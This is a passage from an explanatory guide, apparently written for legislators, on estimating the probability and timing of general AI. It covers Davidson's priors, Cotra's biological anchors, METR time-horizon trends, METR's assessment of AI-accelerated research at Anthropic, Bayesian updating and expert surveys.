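3. The chance of failing next year is therefore (N − 1)/N. If that year fails, the chance of failing in the year after it is N/(N + 1), and so on. Multiplying a hundred of these fractions cancels almost everything and leaves (N − 1)/(N + 99).
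4. The chance of success at some point in the next 100 years is 1 − (N − 1)/(N + 99).

General AI was not built in any of the 70 years from 1956 to 2025, so n = 70. With f = 1/300, N is 370 and the chance is 1 − 369/469, or about 21%. The table repeats the calculation for other values of f. Its second column shows the chance that a forecaster using each value would have given in 1956 for the following hundred years.

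| First-trial probability | Chance within 100 years, judged in 1956 | Chance in the next year, after 70 failures | Chance in the next 100 years, after 70 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 9% | 0.09% | 9% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 0.27% | 21% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 0.59% | 37% |
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 99% | 1.4% | 58% |

Seventy years of failed attempts do not on their own make success very unlikely, though people often argue that they do. Someone who expected general AI almost immediately should have become much less confident, and in the table the figure for Laplace's rule falls from 99% to 58%. But someone who started at 25% already expected decades of failure and should have come down only to 21%. A very low estimate today must therefore come mostly from a belief that the problem was extremely hard to begin with.

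### Choosing the first-trial probability

The answer therefore depends mainly on f, the first-trial probability, which nobody can measure. An f of 1/300 gives an even chance of success within 299 years, and an f of 1/100 gives one within 99 years. A legislator can choose f by estimating how many years a well-informed person in 1956 should have expected to wait for an even chance, then dividing one by roughly that number.

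Davidson looks for guidance in four groups of comparable cases:

- Scientific fields that set out to build an ambitious technology have often succeeded. He lists 11 examples, with a median time of 75 years. After allowing for the bias in a list made up of successes, he suggests a 25% chance within a century, which gives 1/300. A more optimistic reading gives 1/50.
- Researchers were trying to build perhaps ten technologies in 2020 that could transform society. If each had a high chance of success, the world would get several such transformations every decade, which seems implausible. This suggests a value below 1/100.
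- Very few technologies have changed work and society as much as general AI might. Counting two of them in history, and allowing for faster technological progress in recent times, gives an upper limit of about 1/130.
- Notable unsolved conjectures in mathematics have about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year. This group has the best data, but Davidson considers it the least informative, because proving a theorem is not much like building general AI.

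Davidson settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value, and calls all the supporting arguments fairly weak. A different list of comparable cases could easily give another number. He suggests testing the method on technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important, but he does not carry out the test, so there is no record of how well the method would have worked.

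It is easy to count the failures twice. The value of f has to be the one that made sense in 1956, before the failures that n counts. If someone sets f at 1/1000 because researchers have already been trying for seventy years, and then enters 70 for n, the same evidence lowers the answer twice.

The other choices matter less. Some people would start counting in 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, which makes n = 26. The central figure then rises from 21% to 24%, and the figure for f = 1/100 from 37% to 44%. Davidson shows that if each failure counts double, the chance of general AI by 2100, as judged in 2020, falls from 33% to 23% for f = 1/100. The formula also assumes that success will come eventually if people keep trying. If a forecaster in 1956 had put a 10% chance on general AI being impossible, seventy years of failure would raise this to 12%,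 and the central figure for the next century would fall from 21% to 19%.

A more serious objection is that the chance of success is not the same every year. General AI was surely less likely in 1957 than in 1970, because it needs several advances that nobody could have made in the first year. Davidson therefore tried a model in which researchers have to solve several separate problems. Holding the chance for the first century fixed, he found that the chance of general AI by 2036, as judged in 2020, rose from 4.2% with one problem to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. The chance rises because the model moves probability out of the early decades, which have already passed. But the model assumes that the forecaster has no idea how many of the problems are still unsolved, and someone who knew that most were unsolved would have to lower the estimate.

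The method excludes current AI capabilities by design, so it gives the same probability with GPT-6 Astra in existence as it would if research had stalled in 1975. For a legislator who has not yet considered current systems, 20% over the next century is a reasonable starting point, and anything from about 10% to 40% is defensible. Even 10% is a hundred times the chance of a civilisation-threatening asteroid impact in the same period.

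### Counting research effort instead of years

Counting each year as one trial gives 1960 the same weight as 2025, although far more people worked on AI in 2025. Davidson offers an alternative in which a trial is a 1% increase in the total number of years that researchers have spent on AI. If that total grows by a steady percentage each year, the number of trials per year stays the same, and if the percentage rises, so does the number of trials. He uses percentages because research tends to get harder as a field advances, so an extra thousand researcher-years achieve less than they did at the start.

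The result depends on how fast AI research grows compared with other fields. The effective number of researchers in the United States grew by 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014, which Davidson takes as the ordinary rate. At that rate, counting research effort gives the same answer as counting years. But the number of AI papers grew by about 11% a year in the two decades before his report. At 11%, research effort grows as much in one year as it does in 2.48 years at the ordinary rate, since 1.043 to the power 2.48 is 1.11. This faster growth raised his estimate of the probability of general AI by 2036 from 4.2% to 7.9%.

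The same conversion works for a century. Seventy years of research at 11% growth contain 174 ordinary years of failure, so with f = 1/300, N is 474. If the growth continues, the next hundred years will contain 248 ordinary years, and the chance of success is 1 − 473/721, or 34%. Counting calendar years instead gives 21%.

However, 11% growth for a century would multiply the total effort by about 34,000, which is hard to imagine if people have to do the work. If that growth lasts only twenty more years and then drops to 4.3%, the chance is about 22%, almost the same as before. Faster growth in the past means that more attempts have already failed, which roughly cancels the benefit of twenty more fast years. If instead the number of researchers stopped growing today, each year would add the same amount of work, about 11% of the present total, and the total would be twelve times as large after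 a century. Growth of 4.3% a year would reach that total in 59 years, so the chance would be only 11%.

So the chance ranges from 11% to 34% with the same first-trial probability and the same history, depending only on how fast research grows from now on. Governments and companies partly control that growth by deciding how much to spend on research. A forecast for the century therefore includes a guess about policy, and a legislator considering a policy that would slow research should not treat the forecast as fixed.

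Researchers may also be the wrong thing to count. When Davidson counted each 1% increase in the compute behind the largest AI system as a trial, his central estimate for 2036 rose to 15%, partly because this version gives more weight to a late starting date. The estimate relied on guesses about spending. His cautious guess was that the most expensive training run would cost $100 million by 2036, but Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had already cost more than that. Davidson then gave weight to all three ways of counting, and 10% to the possibility that general AI is impossible, and arrived at 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. His estimates for 2100 ranged from 5% to 35%.

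### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Davidson's, circulated a draft report that used much more information about the technology. She wanted to know when somebody could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her reasoning was roughly as follows:

1. Estimate how much compute it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020.
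2. Estimate how quickly better methods will reduce that amount.
3. Estimate how much compute the largest training run will be able to use each year, from the price of compute and the money that companies are willing to spend.
4. Find the year in which the available compute reaches the required amount.

Nobody knew the answer to the first question, so Cotra used comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. They differ enormously:

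- The lifetime anchor is the computation that a human brain does while growing up. Joseph Carlsmith, another colleague, estimated that matching the brain takes about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Thirty years contain about 10⁹ seconds, so this comes to 10²⁴ FLOP.
- The evolution anchor is the computation done by the nervous systems of all the animals in evolutionary history. Davidson, who worked from Cotra's draft, gives it as 10⁴¹ FLOP.
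- The neural network anchors assume a model about as powerful as the brain and estimate the cost of training it with known methods. The cost depends on how long the model has to act before it can learn whether it did well, which could be seconds or years.
- The genome anchor assumes a model with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes.

Cotra gave these anchors a combined weight of 90%, according to Epoch AI, and kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low.

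Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model at the time, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP and cost $4.6 million. Davidson used Cotra's tentative projections, in which the price of compute falls a hundredfold between 2020 and 2036 and, at the high end, a single training run costs $100 billion by 2036. Such a run would use about 6 × 10²⁹ FLOP, two million times as much as GPT-3. This is far above the lifetime anchor and far below the evolution anchor, so the date depends heavily on how much weight each anchor gets.

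The model's median date for transformative AI was in the early 2050s. In 2022 Cotra moved her own median earlier, to 2040, partly because she had lowered her bar for what counts as transformative. A year later Davidson added the effect of AI systems speeding up AI research, which moved the model's median from 2053 to 2043.

### How the anchors have held up

In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander compares some of the assumptions with what happened, using a review by John Crox and figures from the research group Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute, the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, to grow 3.6-fold each year, but it grew 10.7-fold. They were fairly close on spending and on the price of compute, but they did not account for companies also training each model for longer. Most of the error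 was in the efficiency of the methods, which they had expected to improve by 30% each year but which about tripled each year.

Cotra based her estimate of how fast methods improve mainly on one paper about image-recognition programs. It found that the compute needed to match a 2012 program had fallen 44-fold in seven years, or by a factor of 1.7 a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can improve more easily on a narrow task with a clear score. Later work suggested that methods instead improve faster on hard problems, where more room for improvement remains. Cotra had written that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

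The assumed growth rate of effective compute can change the forecast by a decade. Alexander estimates that the goal requires about 10¹² times as much effective compute as GPT-3. Starting from 2020, growth of 3.6-fold a year would reach that level by 2042, after 22 years, and growth of 10.7-fold a year would reach it by 2032, after 12. Cotra's own median was later than 2042 because her model assumed that spending would grow more slowly once it became a large share of the economy. When Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's version of the model, the median moved to 2030.

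Alexander takes this as a success for the method, since 2030 is close to what many people in the field now expect. That agreement is weak evidence, because people in the field look at the same growth in compute, and nobody will know whether they are right until general AI arrives or the expected date passes without it. Observers have so far tested only how fast compute has grown. How much compute general AI needs is still unknown, except that the largest training runs passed the lifetime anchor's 10²⁴ FLOP by 2022 without producing it.

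Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, criticised the anchors because he saw no reason why the computation in brains or evolution should predict what a quite different kind of machine needs. He expected new methods to make the calculation irrelevant. He argued that people should therefore expect AI before the 2050s, because it could come from either current methods or new ones. Armstrong and Sotala had made a related point in 2012. They distinguished progress that takes hard work and money from progress that needs a new insight, and warned that extrapolating from computer hardware is valid only if no new insight is needed. Alexander thinks no break with existing methods has occurred so far. If one is needed, a date based on compute alone is too early.

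The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that the model was an elaborate way of assuming that computers would keep getting cheaper. If they do, there will eventually be enough compute for almost any anchor. He also noted that little research supported the figure for better methods. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems, added that Cotra had used single values for uncertain quantities such as this one, which made the model overconfident. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those Alexander now considers typical. A forecaster using such a model should therefore enter a range for every growth rate and spend the most time on the rate that changes the forecast date most.

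Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run Open Philanthropy, accepted most of the specific criticisms. But, as the title of his essay *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* indicates, he valued the method for setting limits on the date. This more modest use suits a question about the next century. Suppose that general AI needs as much compute as the evolution anchor, 10⁴¹ FLOP, and that somebody is willing to spend a trillion dollars, a little under 1% of the world's yearly output, on one training run. At the price of GPT-3's training, a trillion dollars buys about 6.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, so training would have to become about 1.5 trillion times cheaper. If the price of compute falls a hundredfold every 16 years, as Cotra projected, that would happen in about 2117. If methods also improve by 30% a year, it would happen in about 2071.

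Even the evolution anchor is not a strict upper limit. It leaves out the compute needed to simulate the world in which the animals lived, and intelligence may have evolved partly by luck. The calculation also extends trends in price and efficiency for many decades, as Nostalgebraist complained. If compute stopped getting cheaper in 2040 while methods kept improving by 30% a year, the date would move from 2071 to about 2105. If methods also stopped improving in 2040, a trillion dollars would never buy enough compute.

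## Adjusting for the present pace of research

The starting estimate of about 20% over the next century does not account for what today's AI systems can do. To adjust it, a forecaster has to measure how fast AI is improving and then judge whether that improvement leads to general AI. The measurements are more reliable than the judgement, though during 2026 AI systems exceeded the range of one of the best measures.

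### What the measures show

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can do. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR estimates it:

1. Pay professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and average the times of those who succeed.
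2. Run the model six times on each task.
3. Fit a curve that gives the model's chance of success, p, on a task that takes a person time t. The curve has the form p = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵏ), where k measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.
4. Read off h, the length at which the chance of success is 50%.

Models usually finish tasks several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours. The model's chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another, so it is not 50% on each. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always completed about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

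METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 of 33 models on a larger set of tasks. Most of the new values fell within the old margins of error, but growth since 2024 now looked closer to tenfold a year, a doubling in under four months. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, but warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which found no later update in METR's data as of 6 October.

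The Epoch Capabilities Index partly avoids this problem. It combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, by estimating the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model that best explain the scores. Epoch AI can then add a harder benchmark without starting a new trend line. Epoch used four measures to test whether progress had accelerated. On three, models that reason step by step before answering improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth, which uses a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Within the same few months, companies began training models to reason, using more compute for each answer, and relying more on trial-and-error training, so Epoch cannot say exactly what caused the change.

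AI performance on hard benchmarks can improve quickly. In *Inside the AI Index*, a summary of Stanford University's annual survey of the field, Lynch (2026) reports that AI agents' success rate on Terminal-Bench, a collection of practical computer tasks, rose from 20% in 2025 to 77.3% by April 2026. On a set of cybersecurity problems, it rose from 15% in 2024 to 93%. But models still lagged behind people at telling the time, multi-step planning and financial analysis. General AI has to do nearly all cognitive work, so its arrival depends on the skills that improve most slowly, and a rising average score can hide slow progress in those skills.

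### Extending the trend

The number of doublings needed to reach a longer time horizon is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the target to the present value. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 10.4 times the present 16 hours, or 3.4 doublings. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 7.0 doublings. The table shows how long these doublings take under different assumptions.

| Starting horizon and assumed growth | Months until a working month | Months until a working year |
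|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, doubling every 4 months | 14 | 28 |
| 16 hours, doubling every 7 months | 24 | 49 |
| 16 hours, first doubling in 4 months, each later one 20% slower | 17 | 51 |
| 16 hours, first doubling in 4 months, each later one 10% faster | 12 | 21 |
| 6 hours (80% success), doubling every 4 months | 19 | 34 |
| 6 hours (80% success), doubling every 7 months | 34 | 59 |

If the horizon was 16 hours in May 2026 and kept doubling at a constant rate, it would reach a working month between July 2027 and May 2028, and a working year between September 2028 and June 2030.

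The rows with changing doubling times matter most over longer periods. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, any number of doublings would fit within 40 months, so the horizon would become infinite before the end of 2029. That cannot happen, but it shows why forecasters who expect acceleration give such early dates. If each doubling instead takes 20% longer, the wait for a horizon of one working year nearly doubles, from 28 months to 51.

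### Why the extrapolation may mislead

Nobody knows the starting value precisely. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February 2026, ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". The ends of the interval are 3.7 doublings apart, or 15 months at the faster rate and 26 months at the slower one.

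A 50% chance of success is also far too low for most jobs. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimated that Mythos would have a horizon of about 40 hours at 50% success and 6 hours at 80%. The table uses his 6 hours for its last two rows. If METR's curve has the right shape, those two numbers imply a horizon of only about four and a half minutes at 99%. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, but it expects them to grow at about the same rate as the others. If so, requiring more reliability makes the dates later, but the trend continues. Running a model several times helps only where somebody can easily recognise the right answer. It does not help when the model fails every time, as GPT-5 did on a third of the tasks.

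METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Each one is self-contained and has a clear goal, so a program can mark the result. The people METR times are as new to the task as the model, so an "eight-hour" task would take a new employee or a freelancer eight hours. An experienced employee might need much less time. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program marked it.

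In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real research work than METR's trend would predict. If real work lags by a fixed factor of ten but improves at the same rate, it reaches any given horizon 3.3 doublings later, which is a delay of 13 to 23 months. METR expects horizons to differ between kinds of work by several factors of ten, and a factor of a thousand would add three to six years. But Naam also claims that OpenAI's real-work horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly than the forecasts between June and October 2026. If that continues, the gap widens every year and the extrapolation fails. Four months is a short period, though, and employees may give a better model harder work, which would hide some of its improvement. Naam also had little comparable data from Anthropic. His figures are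 a good reason to doubt the early dates in the table, but they do not yet establish a slower long-term trend.

It is also unclear what horizon would amount to general AI. In 2025 Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* objected to reading METR's trend as a forecast of general AI within five years. It pointed out that language models had beaten people on a reading-comprehension benchmark by 2018 but were still useless for most tasks. If the trend held and the horizon were the right measure, the exact target would matter little. Even a 40-year career, about 80,000 working hours, is only 12.3 doublings from 16 hours, which would take between four and seven years. The main doubt is therefore whether models that can complete longer software tasks would also gain the other abilities general AI needs.

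### The case that general AI is still far off

**Money, compute and data.** In an interview recorded in July 2026, Toby Ord said that a common mistake about AI timelines is to assume that inputs will keep growing at the same rate. Part of the growth in compute came from spending more and from using existing chip factories for AI, and neither can continue for long. According to Lynch, corporate investment in AI was $581.7 billion in 2025, up 130% in a year. At that rate, it would reach about $16 trillion in 2029 and exceed the output of the world economy in 2032. Data is limited too, because each year's new books and scientific papers add little to what people have already written. A third source of recent progress is reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Companies could quickly multiply the compute for it while it was a small part of the cost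 of training, but they can't once it is a large part.

These limits make it likely that the growth of compute will slow within about a decade. Better methods, which have recently tripled training efficiency each year, may make up for some of the slowdown. Even if the horizon took two years to double instead of four months, it would reach a working year in 14 years. That would prove most current predictions wrong but leave plenty of time before 2126. Limits on money and chips are therefore a strong argument against general AI by 2030 but a much weaker one against general AI this century.

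Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that models trained mainly to predict text will not reach human-level intelligence, because text alone does not teach them how the physical world works. He has also argued that their mistakes accumulate. If each step has a chance e of going wrong, an answer of n steps is right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 1%, a 100-step answer is right 37% of the time, and a 1,000-step answer is almost never right. Gary Marcus denies that good benchmark results show a general ability to cope with new situations.

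The formula assumes that no mistake can be corrected. METR describes a typical long task as debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem. A model that completes half of such tasks must either correct many of its own mistakes or make extremely few. If it corrected none, it would have to go wrong on fewer than 0.07% of the steps in a 1,000-step task. The growth of time horizons is therefore good evidence against the claim that accumulating errors limit language models to short tasks. It is weaker evidence against LeCun's point about the physical world, since METR tests work done on a computer. The unevenness that Lynch reports is also what Marcus would expect. If LeCun and Marcus are right, researchers have a century to find the different method that general AI needs.

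Ord points out that recent leaps are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where a model can attempt a problem many times and a program can check the answer. An AI that learned to run a café in the same way would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable cafés. Simulations could replace some real practice, and a model may learn from written accounts of how other people run theirs, but there is little theory about how a system would become better than people at this kind of work. This is perhaps the best argument for a long delay, because work that can't be checked automatically makes up a large part of the economy. It also explains why programming benchmarks could rise quickly while other skills do not.

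Ord also warns against assuming that the current benchmark is the last one. Until the twentieth century, mathematicians spent about half their time on numerical calculation. Calculators took this over, and from about 1980 software took over much of the algebra. Both times, mathematicians still had work that nobody had automated. If AI now takes over proving theorems, they will still have to choose which questions are worth asking and invent new fields, as Claude Shannon did with information theory. Ord says current systems have not shown they can do this, though he does not claim they never will. A benchmark score that rises from 20% to 77% in a year therefore shows rapid progress, but not how much AI still has to learn to do.

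In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, dismissed the work of AI agents as slop and thought general AI was about ten years away. W. F. Twyman, in *Daily AI Report from D.C*, describes how Karpathy's tone changed that December, after he had tried newer programming agents. Karpathy then wrote that his profession was being "dramatically refactored". His change of mind about programming doesn't imply that he withdrew his estimate for general AI. But even ten years leaves little time to legislate. If general AI arrived in October 2035, lawmakers would have only until October 2027 to propose a law that takes eight years to put in place.

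If AI were close to doing nearly all cognitive work, people who use it should be getting much more done, but its effects on output have been weak. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI on their own projects, although they believed it had made them faster. In medicine, Lynch reports that doctors in some hospitals spent up to 83% less time writing notes, but only 5% of more than 500 studies of clinical AI used real clinical data.

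METR's trial used tools that are now old, and it has been difficult to repeat. METR reported in February 2026 that developers held back tasks because they expected AI to speed them up, which removes the cases where AI helps most. Many also run several agents at once, so the time spent on each task no longer measures their output. Companies may also need years to reorganise their work around a new tool. Ord compares even a superintelligent system to a brilliant graduate who has never had a job, and thinks it might need six months to twenty years to reach senior level, depending on the profession. Weak effects on output are good evidence that present systems are not general AI, but weaker evidence about systems a few years from now.

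### AI that does AI research

Every calculation with a fixed doubling time assumes that research continues at about its present speed. If AI systems speed up the research that improves them, the doubling times shrink and the projected dates move earlier. This is the largest uncertainty about the pace, and until recently almost all the evidence on it came from AI companies.

Much of that evidence was poor. In May 2026, METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey that was uninformative because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. Anthropic soon published a more objective figure, reporting that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter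 of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that this would more than double a researcher's total output, provided that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. For example, if writing code accounts for a third of the value of a researcher's work in a standard economic model, eight times as much code raises total output by a factor of the cube root of eight, which is two. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

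Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached this point. It then let METR examine its internal data for eleven weeks.

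METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its main findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the present acceleration to the use of AI, with much uncertainty.

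The acceleration was hard to see from outside. Anthropic's index had been rising by about 13.6 points a year when Mythos Preview came in 5.8 points above the trend, or about five months' progress. Claude Opus 4.7, released afterwards, was back near the old trend, so Mythos could have been a single jump. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic then finished training three more models between July and October, which it had not released when METR published its report. Including them makes the whole trend look steeper. A hiring spree, new data or a breakthrough could also have started the acceleration, but 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that these do not explain how long it has lasted.

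Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR's own team did not fully agree, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that revealing what drives the speed-up could help other companies go faster. METR also warned that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

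In a separate review of Anthropic's August risk report (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low but thought they had plausibly already crossed the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic changed its position, saying in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold by itself. The two statements are compatible because the threshold covers both expected and observed progress. A company about to sell shares has a reason to make its progress look fast, but meeting the threshold also commits Anthropic to expensive security and monitoring. METR's judgement therefore deserves more weight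 than the company's, even with the redactions.

### How much faster the researchers must be

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than a doubling of researchers' work. Cotra's reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Capabilities depend on training compute and on the efficiency of the methods. If compute contributes between half as much growth as methods and the same amount, and only methods speed up, they have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up comes from AI, she uses a range of 2 to 3.
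2. Better methods need both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and experiment compute grows no faster than before, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in methods, i.e. between 4 and 9.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the contribution of AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. This raises her estimate to about 10.

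Her result is close to what Anthropic employees reported in informal polls, where users of the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. But METR considers these polls very weak evidence, and the calculation depends on weighting labour and compute equally. If labour mattered twice as much as compute, a threefold speed-up in methods would need about 5 times as much labour instead of 9.

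An experiment with autonomous agents gave a much less impressive result. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Volunteers had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, and each further 1% improvement cost an estimated $2,500 in labour. METR gave each model up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 improved the record by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, while the older GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress. Even the best models were cheaper than people only on budgets up to about $3,300.

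The contest result doesn't contradict METR's findings at Anthropic, where people still direct the research and use AI mainly as an assistant. McCandlish says METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. The contest also started from a program that volunteers had already improved at least 77 times, and its models were weaker than Anthropic's internal ones. But the result still suggests that research without people is further off than a tenfold increase in productivity would imply.

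### Whether the acceleration feeds itself

If better AI speeds up research, and research produces better AI, progress could keep accelerating on its own. In July 2026, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham of METR presented a model of whether this feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself.

Suppose AI does all the research, software twice as good does twice as much research per month, and the latest doubling of software quality took 12 months. Let r be the number of times quality doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Because ideas get harder to find, the next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. The AI now works twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 12 × 2^(1/r)/2 months.

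- With r = 2, the factor is 0.71. The next doublings take 8.5 months, 6 months and so on, and progress accelerates.
- With r = 1, every doubling takes 12 months.
- With r = 0.5, the factor is 2. The next doublings take 24 and 48 months, and progress slows down even though AI does all the research.

Experiments also need compute. If labour and compute matter equally and compute stays fixed, doubling the quality of the software speeds up research by a factor of only the square root of two. In that case, r must exceed 2 before progress accelerates. A measured doubling of the pace therefore does not prove that an explosion has begun. It could result from handing much of the programming over to AI once, after which the remaining human work and the supply of compute determine the pace.

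Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly stop progress in the next twelve months, but it is not confident about this, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. Ord thinks an explosion is possible but unlikely. He expects programming to speed up more than choosing experiments and inventing new concepts, and even complete automation might run into growing complexity or fundamental limits. Much depends on whether AI research consists mainly of small improvements, which current systems can help find, or also needs rare new ideas.

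Even a temporary acceleration matters for governance, because legislatures do not speed up with research. If AI improves twice as fast, sixteen years of progress at the old rate will occur during the eight years it takes to pass a law.

### Revising the starting probability

A forecaster can use Bayes' rule to combine this evidence with the starting probability. They estimate how much more likely the evidence would be if general AI will arrive by 2126 than if it will not, then multiply the starting odds by that ratio. A starting probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. If the evidence is five times as likely when general AI is coming, the odds become 5 to 4, a probability of about 56%.

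| Starting probability | Evidence 2 times as likely | 5 times as likely | 20 times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 36% | 69% |
| 20% | 33% | 56% | 83% |
| 40% | 57% | 77% | 93% |

Nobody can measure the ratio, but between 5 and 20 seems reasonable. Models now do a wide range of work that people thought needed general intelligence, and they have begun to speed up their own development. This would be surprising if general AI were more than a century away. From a starting point of 20%, a ratio in that range gives a chance of 56% to 83%. Someone who thinks that rapid progress on tasks with checkable answers would probably have happened anyway, as it did with calculators, might choose a ratio of 2.

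The easiest mistake here is to count the same evidence several times. Time horizons, the Epoch index and Anthropic's version of that index all depend heavily on programming and other work that software can grade, so they should not each receive a separate factor of five. Slow progress on planning or messy work should also lower the ratio.

Much of the added probability belongs in the next two decades, because the growth in spending that drives the present pace cannot last much longer than that. Ord suggests that if ever larger models have not produced extremely powerful AI by the early or mid-2030s, general AI may require new ideas. In that case, a forecaster should move much of the way back towards the starting estimate.

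## Using expert surveys and forecasts

Legislators can compare their own estimate with the forecasts of AI researchers and professional forecasters. Published central estimates for when general AI will be built range from 2027 to 2116. Much of that spread comes from differences in what was asked, who answered and when, so a date is of little use without those details.

### The AI Impacts surveys

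AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, runs the largest series of surveys. It asks researchers who have recently published at leading AI conferences when machines will be able to do every task, or every occupation, better and more cheaply than people. The table shows the years by which the respondents as a group gave each a 50% chance of happening.

| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Every task | Every occupation |
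|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

AI Impacts calculates these years from three pairs of a year and a probability that each researcher supplies. It fits a smooth curve to each researcher's pairs, averages the curves, and reports the year in which the average reaches 50%. The reported years are therefore not simple medians of the researchers' answers.

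The forecast date for AI being able to do every task hardly changed over six years, then moved 13 years closer in little more than one. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* closed on 3 August 2022, almost four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Researchers who answered the next survey, in autumn 2023, had seen both ChatGPT and GPT-4. Those releases probably explain most of the change, although the 2023 survey also covered more conferences and so reached somewhat different people.

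AI Impacts published its next survey in September 2026, but respondents answered it in December 2024. At the doubling times METR has estimated, the time horizon of the best models grew between 8-fold and 38-fold in those 21 months. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, recalls that forecasts became much shorter early in 2025, after OpenAI's first reasoning models, and then longer than before in the second half of the year. The survey is therefore useful for measuring how researchers' opinions changed between 2023 and the end of 2024, but a legislator should not quote it as the view of experts in late 2026. The delay does let anyone check the respondents' shortest-term predictions already.

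### Every task and every occupation

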